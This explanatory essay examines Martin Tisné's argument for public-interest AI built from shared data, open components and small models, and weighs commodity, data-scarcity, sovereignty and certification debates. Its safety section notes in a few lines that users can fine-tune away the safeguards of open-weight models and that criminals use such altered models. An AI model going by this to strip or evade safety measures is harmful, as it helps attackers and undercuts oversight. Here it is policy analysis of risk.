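# Martin Tisné's Case for Public-Interest AI as Shared Public Infrastructure

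## What does Martin Tisné mean by public-interest AI?

Public-interest AI is artificial intelligence built and governed to serve collective needs, such as health care or education. The term has no settled definition, and governments, companies and campaigners use it differently. Martin Tisné was France's envoy for public-interest AI at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Paris in February 2025. At the summit he founded Current AI, a nonprofit partnership to fund and build public-interest AI. He argues that countries and the public should make AI together from shared datasets, open components and small models for particular purposes, so that they depend less on a few private laboratories.

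### His route to AI

Tisné worked on government transparency before he turned to AI. He founded the Open Government Partnership with the Obama White House. Its member governments commit to greater openness, and it grew to more than 70 countries. According to his biography at the Paris Peace Forum, he also initiated the International Open Data Charter, a set of principles for publishing government data. He then ran the data and digital rights programme at Luminate, a philanthropic organisation.

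In November 2023, Tisné became chief executive of the AI Collaborative, an initiative of The Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar. According to the Forum's biography, the initiative's purpose is to help regulate AI on democratic principles and give the public a voice in that regulation. The biography doesn't mention building AI, a goal that came with the Paris summit. France appointed five thematic envoys for the summit. Tisné's contact group on public-interest AI had more than 200 members and met three times between June 2024 and the summit. He now chairs Current AI's board, according to a profile by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank.

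### Four terms

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't easily be stopped from using, such as street lighting. Data meets only the first of these conditions. It is non-rivalrous, as the advocacy group Public Knowledge points out, so a hospital's scans can be used to train more than one model, but the hospital can refuse to share them. Much of Tisné's programme is about getting this kind of data into use on terms that patients would accept.

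Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems on which many public and private services run. One example is Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant payment system, which lets a shopper pay by phone at a market stall. Samdub (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure at a Turning Point*, traces the term to discussions about openness that began around 2012. Funders and policymakers later settled on a three-part model of digital identity, payments and data exchange. AI models are not among the three parts, although Samdub finds that the scope is widening.

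Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. A clinic could run such a model on its own computer and summarise patients' letters without sending them to an outside company. It might still not know what data the developer used for training, since many developers publish the weights but not the data. The clinic would also have to find its own safety tools and technical staff. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, makes this point about European organisations in general.

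The AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI. Tisné's February 2026 essay *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* lists four: infrastructure (chips and cloud services), models, data and applications. Suppose a farmer in northern Nigeria asks a phone app, in Hausa, about a sick goat. The app is the application layer. A language model trained on Hausa texts and recordings that somebody collected composes the answer, and chips in a data centre do the computing. Each layer could be owned by a different organisation in a different country.

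### The data essays

Between 2018 and 2021, Tisné published several essays on personal data, and much of what he later said about AI builds on them. In *It's time for a Bill of Data Rights* (*MIT Technology Review*, December 2018), he attacked the slogan "You own your data!" Reformers such as the legal scholar Eric Posner and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier wanted the law to treat data as a possession, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg used similar language.

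Tisné replied that one person's data is of little use to an insurer or a marketer until a company analyses it with data from thousands of others and sorts everyone into types, such as "heavy smoker with a drink habit". Owning your record does not make unfair sorting fair. Hiding the record does not help much, because the company can still draw conclusions about you from people who resemble you. He therefore proposed rights instead of ownership. An extract at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists three of them: security against unreasonable surveillance, freedom from covert manipulation, and freedom from unfair discrimination on the basis of data.

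In a passage of the same essay that Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, Tisné made a comparison he went on to use for years. He likened data to greenhouse gases because each small loss of privacy does almost no harm, but the total damages society. He devoted a separate essay to the idea, *Data isn't the new oil, it's the new CO2*, after hearing a BBC debate about whether people who give up their privacy online have only themselves to blame. Tisné thought they did not, for two reasons. First, people who must click "agree" to get a service they need have not really chosen anything. Second, refusing achieves little, because other people's consent affects him just as their exhaust fumes do, whatever he drives. If he stays off Facebook, everyone around him has still joined, and there are just as many data points with which to target him.

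This claim is a little too strong. When millions of similar people have joined, a company can guess the habits of someone who refuses to. But for a rare cancer, or a language with few texts online, there isn't enough other data to make up for a refusal, so each one leaves a gap. This exception matters for his later work because he now wants AI developers to have this kind of scarce data.

The fullest version of the argument is a paper for Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Tisné (2020), in *The Data Delusion*, separated three ways in which data hurts people:

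- Individual harm: an employer turns down an applicant because of data about that applicant, such as age. Existing law covers this well.
- Inferred harm: researchers took public photos from a dating site to develop software that guesses people's sexuality. The people at risk include everyone whom such software later labels, whether or not they ever posted a photo.
- Optimised harm: YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from political rallies to conspiracy theories. People who never open the site bear part of the cost.

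Data-protection law assumes a link between a company that holds data and an identifiable person whom the data describes. In the dating-site and YouTube cases that link is weak or missing, so nobody is well placed to sue. The small sums per person make suing harder still. By Tisné's figures, Facebook's net income in 2018 was $22 billion, but it made only about $10 per user, roughly the loss that any one person could demonstrate. He wanted a "Public Interest Data Bill" that would require transparency about automated decisions, give the public a say before an algorithm goes into use, and provide for sanctions.

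His 2021 essay, *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy*, turned to existing legal tools, including the group lawsuit and France's 2016 Digital Republic law. Under that law, anyone can request the source code behind a public body's automated decisions, so an advocacy group can do so without first finding an injured person to represent. One of his examples was the Fitbit, a wearable health tracker. In Becker's Hospital Review's summary, he argued that Google's promise to keep wearers' health data from advertisers is a distraction, because Google does not depend on any individual's data. He was still working on collective harm in June 2023, when he chaired a session on it at the digital-rights conference RightsCon. The speakers included Tennison (2023, *Re-imagine Data Rights Now!*).

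### What carried over to AI

Tisné kept the premise that data has its effects in the aggregate. In the essays, he uses it to explain harm and argue for regulation. Aggregation also creates value, which the essays treat mostly as a source of company profit. If pooled records are worth far more than separate ones, a public body that pools them could produce something valuable for everybody.

In 2025, Tisné told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that the bottleneck was data, not computing power (*France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Much of the data researchers would need to help cure cancer, for instance, is not on the internet. Governments often hold such data, or could create it where companies cannot, provided they do so in "a secure and privacy-preserving way".

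The CO2 comparison doesn't fit Tisné's newer position well, because nobody wants more emissions, but he now wants more data to be used. In 2020 he also worried that fear of disease would lead people to give up privacy, and a national cancer dataset raises the same risk. Since individual consent is not enough to control how data is used, he looks to data trusts and other forms of data stewardship, in which a trusted body manages access on behalf of the people concerned. He concedes in the 2026 essay that few if any of these have reached a useful scale, so for now this part of his idea is more a subject for research than a working method.

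Tisné's regulatory ideas also carried over into Current AI, in a softer form. The release that announced it, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists Current AI's areas of work as data, openness and accountability, with accountability covering transparency, auditing and public engagement. This is close to the bill Tisné sketched in 2020, but without the sanctions, which a funding body has no power to impose.

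### The Paris statement

Tisné's most compact account of public-interest AI is a statement in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. He wrote that the decisions AI models prompt can change women's chances of getting a job, affect whether researchers find treatments for diseases that nobody can cure yet, and make opportunities more or less equal. He called these decisions "collective choices" and insisted that "society must remain in control."

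Tisné's reasoning is the same as in his essays on data. When an employer's software ranks job applicants, an individual woman cannot opt out of the pattern it has learned from other people's careers. Whoever sets the software's aims, today usually a company, decides for all the applicants.

This does not yet show that the public should build anything. A government could accept every word and simply regulate the companies. The argument for building comes from three problems that the summit's organisers, writing in their own name below Tisné's statement, expected if AI continued on its course:

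- Inequality would grow between those who control AI and those who use it.
- A small circle of private actors would hold the advances, at the expense of other developers and of countries with no leverage over the technology.
- Societies would miss chances to solve problems such as cancer, because public-interest projects are fragmented and data is scarce.

Regulators can act on inequality and concentration, for example through competition law, but they cannot create missing datasets. The missed opportunities are therefore the main argument for building public-interest AI, and the problem closest to what Tisné told Kahn. The organisers proposed a global platform to develop "common goods" in data, open models and citizen participation, which any state or organisation could reuse. Current AI grew out of that proposal.

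Tisné does not give a one-sentence definition in these statements, but the criteria he describes are consistent. He judges public-interest AI partly by its results. In his Bluesky posts, Tisné (2025) wrote that AI's success "is defined by its outcomes", and that governing it starts with "the outcomes that matter to people". He also judges it by whether people outside a few firms can use, adapt and check the technology. For this he looks to open-source tools and to smaller models for specific uses, which he says developers can more easily keep free of bias. Ownership matters less, and private companies can take part. Google and Salesforce were among Current AI's core partners at the launch.

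Others have defined the term more loosely. Writing for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which maintains a standard for open digital products, Gimpel (2024) defined it broadly in *Toward public interest AI* as AI that serves humankind's "long-term survival and well-being". This definition gives a purpose but leaves open who controls the system. Just after the summit, the podcast Computer Says Maybe recorded a live discussion of what people there might have meant by a phrase they "kept saying". Tisné's meaning is also unclear. He wants "society" to remain in control, but in his statement he does not specify through which body, or who decides when two parts of society want different things from a hiring system. He was more specific in 2020, when he wanted the law to require public input before an algorithm went into use.

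### His words and other people's

"Public interest AI" is Tisné's own label. It was in his title as envoy, and he used it for his talk at the Public AI Seminar on 20 May 2025. He also speaks of "the public good", meaning the general welfare, as when he said at the launch of Current AI that "we can ensure AI serves the public good". The economic term "public goods" comes mostly from people around him. The summit's organisers used it for datasets, open-source tools and training, a group of technology entrepreneurs and investors used it in an open letter, and Kahn used it when paraphrasing Tisné. He does not seem to mind the term, since he thanked the letter's supporters on Bluesky and linked to a report with the phrase in its headline.

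Tisné has used "infrastructure" to mean different things. In 2018 he wrote of a "data-rights infrastructure", meaning laws and technical systems to protect people. In the 2026 essay the word mainly refers to the chips-and-cloud layer of the stack, and he complains that governments concentrate on that layer too much. He proposes a "global, open, resilient, non-aligned stack" that each country can adapt. "Shared public infrastructure" is a fair description of that proposal, though not his phrase. The comparison with highways and electricity grids comes from Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, who argue for Public AI, a separate programme, in UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*.

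Others apply the label "digital public infrastructure", but Tisné does not use it in the 2026 essay, the Paris statement or his remarks at Current AI's launch.

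## Why does he put shared data and open components ahead of a rival frontier model?

Tisné gave his reasons in two places. One is his interview with Kahn during the Paris summit in February 2025. The other is his February 2026 essay, which the Groupe d'études géopolitiques published just before the next summit, in Delhi. Together they make this argument:

1. Almost no country can own every layer of the AI stack. The whole costs too much, and few countries have the expertise and energy.
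2. Models of similar ability are becoming commodities, which means that buyers care little who made them.
3. The value therefore lies in applications that suit a country's own people, and these depend on local data.
4. Data is scarcer than computing power.
5. Middle powers, the countries other than the US and China with some capacity to shape AI, should therefore share one open stack and own only the parts they must.

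The claims about commodities and data matter most to his argument. If either is wrong, middle powers might do better to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), alone or together.

### No country owns the whole stack

Tisné makes an exception for the United States and China, but even they depend on others. According to Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. ASML in turn relies on more than 5,000 suppliers, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Illusion of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

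Building a rival frontier model would also be very expensive. Campaigners for a European stack want €300 billion over ten years, while five American technology companies planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

So no country can do this alone, but several could pool their money to build a frontier model. Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan, who advocate Public AI, want something close to that. They wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that middle powers must collaborate and close the gap with frontier models, but Tisné thinks the gap matters less than they do.

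### Are models becoming commodities?

Tisné accepts "important differences at the frontier", but says that for most public-interest uses the product matters more than the model inside it. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' letters can choose among many models that do the job.

Recent measurements mostly support him. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models of 3 December 2026 and looked up when a closed model had first matched each one's score. This was 93 days earlier for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

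Businesses seem willing to accept a lag of this size. American companies increasingly build on Chinese open-weight models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic commercially successful.

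Publishing the weights also lets suppliers compete to run the same model. Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights are public, other companies can host K3 and customers can choose the cheapest provider.

However, the lag depends on the skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Open models may therefore do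 better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work, such as answering a question in Hausa about a sick goat.

In *L’IA ne sera pas l’abondance, mais la rareté*, Anton Leicht (2026) doubts that strong models will stay easy to get and criticises middle powers for planning to get by on "good enough" ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity capabilities, and offered it only to a short list of US-based companies. OpenAI then restricted a comparable model. Leicht expects such limits to become more common because of fear of misuse, scarce computing power and the US government's interest in controlling access.

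He adds that developers a few months behind the frontier owe part of their success to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the leading laboratories prevent this, open models could fall further behind. But the laboratories haven't cut off access to the frontier, since Claude Fable 5.2, the top model in Raschka's comparison, is publicly available.

How much this hurts Tisné's case depends on the task. When a frontier lab trains a better model, software that reads mammograms works as well as before, but a hospital's computer security gets weaker because an attacker may be using the new model. The commodity claim therefore holds for much of health care, education and administration, but not for cybersecurity or other contests against a rival, and governments have to do both kinds of work.

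### Is data the bottleneck?

Tisné writes that over the past ten years, the computing power a given sum buys has doubled about every two years, while the ways people would trust to share personal data have hardly improved.

He also questions the relevance of scaling laws, which hold that models become more powerful as developers add size, data and computing power. He says that researchers disagree about whether these laws still apply, and that they matter mostly at the frontier. The claim that they matter mostly at the frontier is easier to defend, since frontier models have kept improving. In Raschka's figures, the best public score rose from 323 in June 2026 to 368 in December.

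Running a finished model also takes computing power. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that free weights are useless to most people without expensive hardware or a company to host the model. Moonshot's subscription freeze resulted from a shortage of computing power for running models. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the EU has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% for the US.

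Tisné calls data centres necessary but not sufficient. His claim fits projects that need records nobody has yet brought together better than it fits a free national chatbot. Millions of people would use the chatbot every day, and computing would soon cost more than the data.

### The breast-cancer example

Tisné writes in the essay that doctors have become better at detecting and preventing breast cancer. To find a cure, he thinks, AI models will need records of how patients' treatment turned out, and probably their genetic data too. A scan shows only the tumour, so to learn which drug helps which patient, a model also needs data on what each patient took, whether her cancer came back, how long she lived, and which mutations she and the tumour carried.

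Usually no single organisation has all of this. A hospital holds the treatment notes, a laboratory may hold the genetic sequence, and a registry records the death. Suppose a woman has surgery in Lyon and relapses eight years later in Brussels. If nobody joins the two records, the hospital in Lyon may still count her as cured. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU has 27 different regimes for health data, so joining records across borders is a legal problem as well as a technical one.

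Privacy-preserving access would let researchers learn from such records without taking copies. One method is to send the model to each hospital, train it there, and bring back only the changes to its weights. Another is to give approved researchers access to a secure system. UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic data, already checks researchers' credentials. Neither method fully protects privacy, because a model can memorise parts of the records it learns from. Tisné wants investment in this problem of "how to separate the data from the model".

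A data steward would handle questions that software can't settle, such as which researchers may use the records and for what purpose, and would shut out anyone who broke the terms. Tisné says patients need to know that their data won't affect their insurance rates, mortgage applications or jobs.

A steward can refuse an insurer's request for data, but it can't stop the insurer from using a published finding about a gene. A woman's genome also reveals something about her sister, who never agreed to share anything. Tisné described this kind of harm in his earlier essays on data rights, and preventing it takes legislation.

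This is why he says "we are nowhere near this stage". Data trusts are still too small, and governments are building data centres without the trusted local data to use in them.

Better access may not be enough either. On the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Her argument supports Tisné against anyone who expects a frontier model to cure cancer by itself. But it also means pooling records will achieve little if the records are bad, for example because two hospitals define a relapse differently.

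### Small models and neglected software

Tisné told Kahn that the small models he favours need less energy and are easier to keep free of bias. A hospital can test a model that only reads mammograms on several thousand scans with known results, but nobody can test a chatbot on everything people might ask it. A small model can still be biased if nearly all its training scans come from one ethnic group, because it may then fail everyone else. The remedy is better data.

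He also wants more money for open-source software. He writes that the biggest corporate users pay for the best-known projects, while volunteers maintain most of the smaller programs those projects depend on. One such program might open scan files in hundreds of hospitals. Every hospital benefits from its upkeep whether or not it contributes, so each can leave the others to pay.

Some evidence suggests that such spending pays off. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2021 European Commission study, which found that EU companies invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and estimated the benefit to the European economy at €65–95 billion. Those figures are for ordinary software, and AI models cost much more to run, so the return on open AI could be lower.

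### Sovereignty as resilience

Tisné defines sovereignty as resilience and thinks governments are wrong to equate it with ownership. He argues that a more open stack makes a country more resilient because the country depends less on the choices of a few companies.

He asks governments to sort the AI stack into three groups: parts they must and realistically can control, parts where dependence on foreign suppliers is acceptable or unavoidable for now, and parts to make open source. Morocco, for example, might keep patients' records at home, rent foreign cloud capacity, and work with its neighbours on an open speech model for Arabic dialects.

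Tisné says a state can sometimes exercise sovereignty by opening a market, and his example is open banking in the UK. The UK required its largest banks to let customers share their account data with other companies through a common system. A budgeting app could then work with any of those banks, and the government didn't have to build a bank. A health ministry could likewise require every supplier of hospital software to export records in one format.

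The comparison has two weaknesses. Open banking relies on each customer's consent, which Tisné considers inadequate for data that affects other people. Morocco also lacks the authority over Nvidia that the UK has over its banks.

### Chinese weights and American chips

Tisné calls the shared stack "non-aligned" because it would depend on neither the US nor China. Yet the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. The Global Governance Institute compares them to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, because countries that take the free models now would become dependent later.

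Downloaded weights are safer than a subscription, though. If a Kenyan ministry runs a Chinese model on its own computers, nobody in Beijing can switch it off. The ministry would still have to check the model for censorship and hidden faults, and it would rely on China for the next version. It could also switch to Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months further behind. France's Mistral is a European alternative, but its models trail the leaders by six to twelve months, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

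Hardware is a bigger problem. A Fortune commentary (2025) called sovereignty at the top of the stack "symbolic if the foundations remain foreign". Brookings found that 74% of EU countries rely at least partly on American cloud providers. US law lets American authorities demand data from these companies, even when the servers are abroad. In Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66*, the policy researcher Giorgos Verdi worries that a superpower could cut off a country's access to AI during a dispute.

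Tisné answers that a country can accept dependence when the risk is smaller than the cost of ending it. This is reasonable, but it limits his rule that openness brings resilience. The rule works for data and software, where a country can keep a copy or change supplier, but not for advanced chips, because there is hardly anyone else to buy them from.

### The safety objection

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of models on the sharing site Hugging Face with their safety measures deliberately removed, and says criminals already use altered models in cyberattacks.

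The short lag that supports Tisné's commodity claim makes this worse. The UK's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

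Closed models also help attackers, but their developers can watch for abuse. Anthropic, for instance, uncovered a large espionage campaign whose operators used AI agents. Nobody can do that for a model running on a criminal's own computer.

Tisné doesn't answer this objection in the essay or the interview. He comes closest when he supports auditing, which Current AI funds, and praises ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free, open-source safety tools. Malay Mail (2025) reported that ROOST began at the Paris summit with backing from OpenAI, the games company Roblox and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its tools are meant partly to remove child sexual abuse material from AI datasets and models, according to Mozilla's *ROOST*.

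These tools help organisations that want to be safe, but criminals won't install them. An audit can lead a developer to withhold a dangerous model, but only if it comes before the release and the developer is willing to listen.

Tisné could better answer the objection that open models help attackers by pointing out that it doesn't apply to much of his programme. Publishing a model that only reads mammograms gives an attacker almost nothing, and a ministry that uses an existing open model doesn't make that model any more available to criminals. The objection does apply if a public body funds a new, powerful, general-purpose model and publishes its weights.

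For that case, *Beyond the Binary* and the Centre for Future Generations both reject a simple choice between open and closed models. The Centre would let developers release weak models freely but require stronger evidence of safety as the risk rises. Tisné could adopt this rule, although he would have to loosen his definition of open models as freely available to use, study, modify and share.

Data stewards could also help prevent biological attacks. The Centre points out that the specialised data needed to adapt a model for such an attack is often harder to get than the model. A steward that vets cancer researchers could also keep dangerous data about viruses away from people with no good reason to have it.

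### Bengio's alternative

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants the world to treat advanced AI as a public good, but he reaches different conclusions. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) names three dangers: weak actors could cause destructive chaos, strong actors could concentrate power, and people could lose control of AI systems.

Tisné is mainly concerned with the concentration of power, which open models help reduce. Bengio agrees that they spread power and speed up research. But in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that once open models have dangerous abilities, no one can stop bad actors from using them. Tisné barely mentions loss of control over AI. He brings up "AI alignment", the effort to make AI do what its designers intend, only to explain that his term "non-aligned" refers to geopolitics.

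The two men also mean different things by a public good. Open weights fit the economist's definition well, because any number of people can use them and nobody can shut anyone out. If a model is dangerous, Bengio sees this inability to keep people out as the problem. When he calls advanced AI a global public good, he means that countries should manage it together for everyone's benefit, which may require keeping some people away from it.

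The Logic reports that he also wants governments to require AI developers to submit their products to independent auditors or insurers. Current AI itself can only fund audits, not require them.

Bengio also supports the joint frontier model that Tisné considers unnecessary. In November 2025 he and researchers from several countries called on mid-sized economies to pool computing power, data and talent. They warned that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them must choose between "dependence and weakness", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

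If the main worry is cyberattack or a superpower cutting off access, Bengio's plan addresses it more directly than Tisné's, since a good cancer dataset does not protect a power grid. But Bengio's coalition would have to keep matching the spending of the largest American companies every year, or its model would soon fall behind. Tisné's programme can start with one disease or one language, and the data would still be useful whoever builds the best model.

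## How does his idea relate to digital public goods, digital public infrastructure and Public AI?

Nobody controls the phrase "public good", so Bengio and Tisné can use it to mean different things. "Digital public good" is a narrower term because the Digital Public Goods Alliance decides which products qualify. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT set up the Alliance in 2019 (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, United Nations University, 2026). The Alliance certifies open products that help to meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets for areas such as health, poverty and climate.

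### How the Alliance certifies a product

A developer nominates a product, and the Alliance's staff, the Secretariat, check it against nine indicators. The product must:

- be relevant to the Sustainable Development Goals
- carry an approved open licence
- have a clearly documented owner
- work without closed components, or with open substitutes for them
- come with documentation
- let users export non-personal data in a non-proprietary format
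- comply with privacy law and other laws
- follow open standards and best practices
- avoid harm by design.

Certification lasts a year, after which the Secretariat assesses the product again.

The Secretariat opened the process to AI systems under new rules in May 2025. According to Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, applicants must publish the model's architecture and weights, the code used to prepare the data and to train and test the model, and all the training, validation and testing data. The data must carry licences that let anyone use, change and share it. An open-weight model therefore does not qualify if its developer keeps the training data secret. Applicants must also document the model's known weaknesses and show how they tested it for bias and security.

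The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* lists only three AI systems among 243 certified products. The foreword to the UN University report, from June 2026, gives the number as zero, so the three were probably approved recently.

### Where Tisné and the Alliance agree

Tisné and the Digital Public Goods Alliance both think that good training data is scarce and that markets won't supply enough of it. Gimpel, who leads the Alliance Secretariat's work on AI, argued in 2024 that big technology companies have no commercial reason to pay for local datasets that would help poorer countries. The Alliance has called for open-source tools that countries could use to collect and prepare such data. In *How digital public goods can help unlock the public interest potential*, Nordhaug (2024) gives examples, such as software that extracts text from PDFs or tracks where a dataset came from.

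Both also favour small models made for particular tasks. Gimpel shares Tisné's concerns about bias and the environment, and adds that small models can more easily meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard. In April 2026 the Alliance promoted this approach as "frugal AI", meaning specialised models that learn from local data and run on cheap hardware.

Participants at the Alliance's 2024 members' meeting thought satellite images, climate research and supply-chain records would be easiest to start with, because these contain little personal data. Tisné's main example, by contrast, is cancer records, which are highly personal.

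The Digital Public Goods Alliance also works with Current AI. In October 2026 it launched a collection of certified tools and datasets for AI developers, and named Current AI among the "members and ecosystem partners" it works with on the collection. That phrase covers both groups, so it doesn't show that Current AI is a member. The Alliance's *Who We Are* does list Omidyar Network, which is part of the same philanthropic group as Tisné's AI Collaborative, as a member.

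### Why a cancer model would fail

Suppose several hospitals train a model on confidential patient records to predict which breast-cancer drug will suit which patient. They publish the weights and code, and any clinic can use the model for free.

The hospitals can't get this model certified because the standard requires them both to publish the records and to obey privacy law, which publishing them would almost certainly break. Providing a detailed description of the records or giving approved researchers secure access to them doesn't meet the open-data requirement. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) acknowledge in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that "some genuinely useful systems trained on sensitive data" fail for this reason.

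The standard does leave the hospitals some room:

- They can seek certification for the software alone, such as a program that joins records from different hospitals.
- They can train, validate and test a model only on data they are free to publish. This could include synthetic records, which imitate the patterns in real ones. The model might be less accurate, though, and synthetic records that imitate too closely can expose real patients.
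- They can take a certified model and train it further on their private records. The original keeps its status, since the Alliance doesn't monitor what users do with a product, but the hospitals' version wouldn't qualify.

Failing the test means the hospitals lose a place on a list that governments and funders use to find trustworthy products. It doesn't make a model illegal or mean that the model works against the public interest. Gimpel wrote in 2024 that not all public-interest AI will be a digital public good, partly because people have a right to privacy.

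### The dispute over open data

The council in charge of the Alliance's standard kept this strict rule despite softer advice from a group of experts that the Alliance had convened with UNICEF. The group had recommended publishing as much data as possible, and accepting open samples, synthetic data or instructions for getting access where full release was impossible. Nordhaug (2024), in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, explains that the Alliance already required fully open licences for datasets, and that a looser rule for AI could undermine open data. She also wanted more time to study ways of sharing data responsibly.

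The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, was less strict. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI accepts a description of the training data if a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system. Creative Commons' *Why digital public goods including AI should depend on open data* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that developers who can't share their data should describe it in detail but still call it closed.

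The UN University report, which the Asian Development Bank commissioned, supports more flexibility. Its authors reviewed the literature, interviewed 20 experts and surveyed 37 people, and they reached four main conclusions:

- Openness is a matter of degree and can differ between a system's code, weights, data and documentation.
- An open system doesn't necessarily benefit the public.
- Someone must keep testing a system and handling complaints after its release, because users adapt it and put it to new uses.
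- Poorer countries also need computing power, technical skills and the ability to test systems locally.

Survey respondents who rated open-source status as more important tended to rate public benefit as less important. This pattern reflects the opinions of 37 people and doesn't show that open systems do less good. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI cared more about whether a system was free of charge, which fits the report's conclusion about resources.

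Stinckwich and colleagues recommend describing systems with the Model Openness Framework, which lists 17 components of a model and sorts models into three tiers by how many components the developer has released openly. They also want a "data stewardship pathway" that would allow controlled access to sensitive data, similar to what Tisné proposes for cancer records.

Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied in the same month that the Digital Public Goods Alliance uses the framework too, but accepts only its top tier. They would rather build stewardship tools first and change the standard later. In June 2026 they were reviewing the open-data clause, a year after its last update. The Alliance's account of its members' meeting that November mentions several AI workshops but no change to the clause.

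The strict rule lets an outside researcher use the training data to find out whether a cancer model learned almost entirely from white patients, and to try to build a better one. But waiting for stewardship tools could delay them, because data stewards need money and users to grow, and a recognised certificate would help them attract both. The Alliance could create a second certificate for models trained through an approved steward, and keep "digital public good" for systems whose data anyone can download.

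### Which layers are public goods?

Certification depends heavily on licences, but economists classify goods by use and access. Stinckwich and colleagues use a grid from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, in which a public good is one of four types. Food is a private good, since eating it leaves less for others and sellers can withhold it. A streaming service is a "club good", since another viewer leaves no less for the others but the company can shut out people who don't pay. Fish stocks are a common-pool resource, since each catch leaves fewer fish and it is hard to keep boats away.

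The grid gives different answers for different parts of the AI stack.

| Part of the stack | Does use leave less for others? | Can someone keep users out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | No | Public good |
| Open dataset | Hardly, apart from hosting costs | No | Public good |
| Patient records under a data steward | No | Yes | Club good |
| Computing time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
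| Application | The code, no; the running service, yes | Depends on the licence and the operator | Mixed |

Open datasets are almost as clear a case as published weights, but somebody has to run the server that hosts them. In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance warned that AI companies' automated crawlers were raising costs for open projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

Patient records differ because the steward's job is to keep some people out. The data Tisné most wants to bring into use would therefore be a club good in economic terms. It could still serve the public if the steward admits every qualified researcher and the findings are free to all.

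Computing time used by one person is unavailable to others. Suppose a ministry rents 100 chips for a farming app, and each chip can handle 50 conversations at once. When 5,000 farmers are using the app, the next one has to wait unless the ministry rents another chip.

"Infrastructure" is therefore a better word than "public good" for computing and for running services. One policymaker whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed gave railways, airports, water and electricity as traditional public goods, describing a service that the government guarantees to everyone, including poor and disabled people. Economists would not call these public goods, because a passenger takes up a seat and a household uses up electricity. Guaranteeing such a service requires a yearly budget and rules about who gets served when there isn't enough. A public body that publishes a dataset can do most of the work once,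 although it still has to keep the data up to date.

### Lessons from digital public infrastructure

A digital public good can be one component of digital public infrastructure. MOSIP, for example, is open-source software for national identity systems. Any government can copy it, but issuing identity numbers also requires servers, staff and a legal basis.

The Alliance's own research shows how much work this takes. In 2026 the Secretariat traced 18 software products and found 244 deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Nearly 40% were still being piloted or implemented. Not counting DHIS2, a widely used health-data system, ten countries had several products meant for digital public infrastructure, but the researchers could confirm working connections between the products in only three: Ethiopia, Tonga and the Philippines. In Tonga,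 the civil registry now updates the national identity register automatically.

Tisné's open stack could have the same problem. A country may be able to download a speech model, a safety tool and a farming dataset for free and still lack the engineers to turn them into a service. Current AI or its partners would have to fund that engineering as well as the components.

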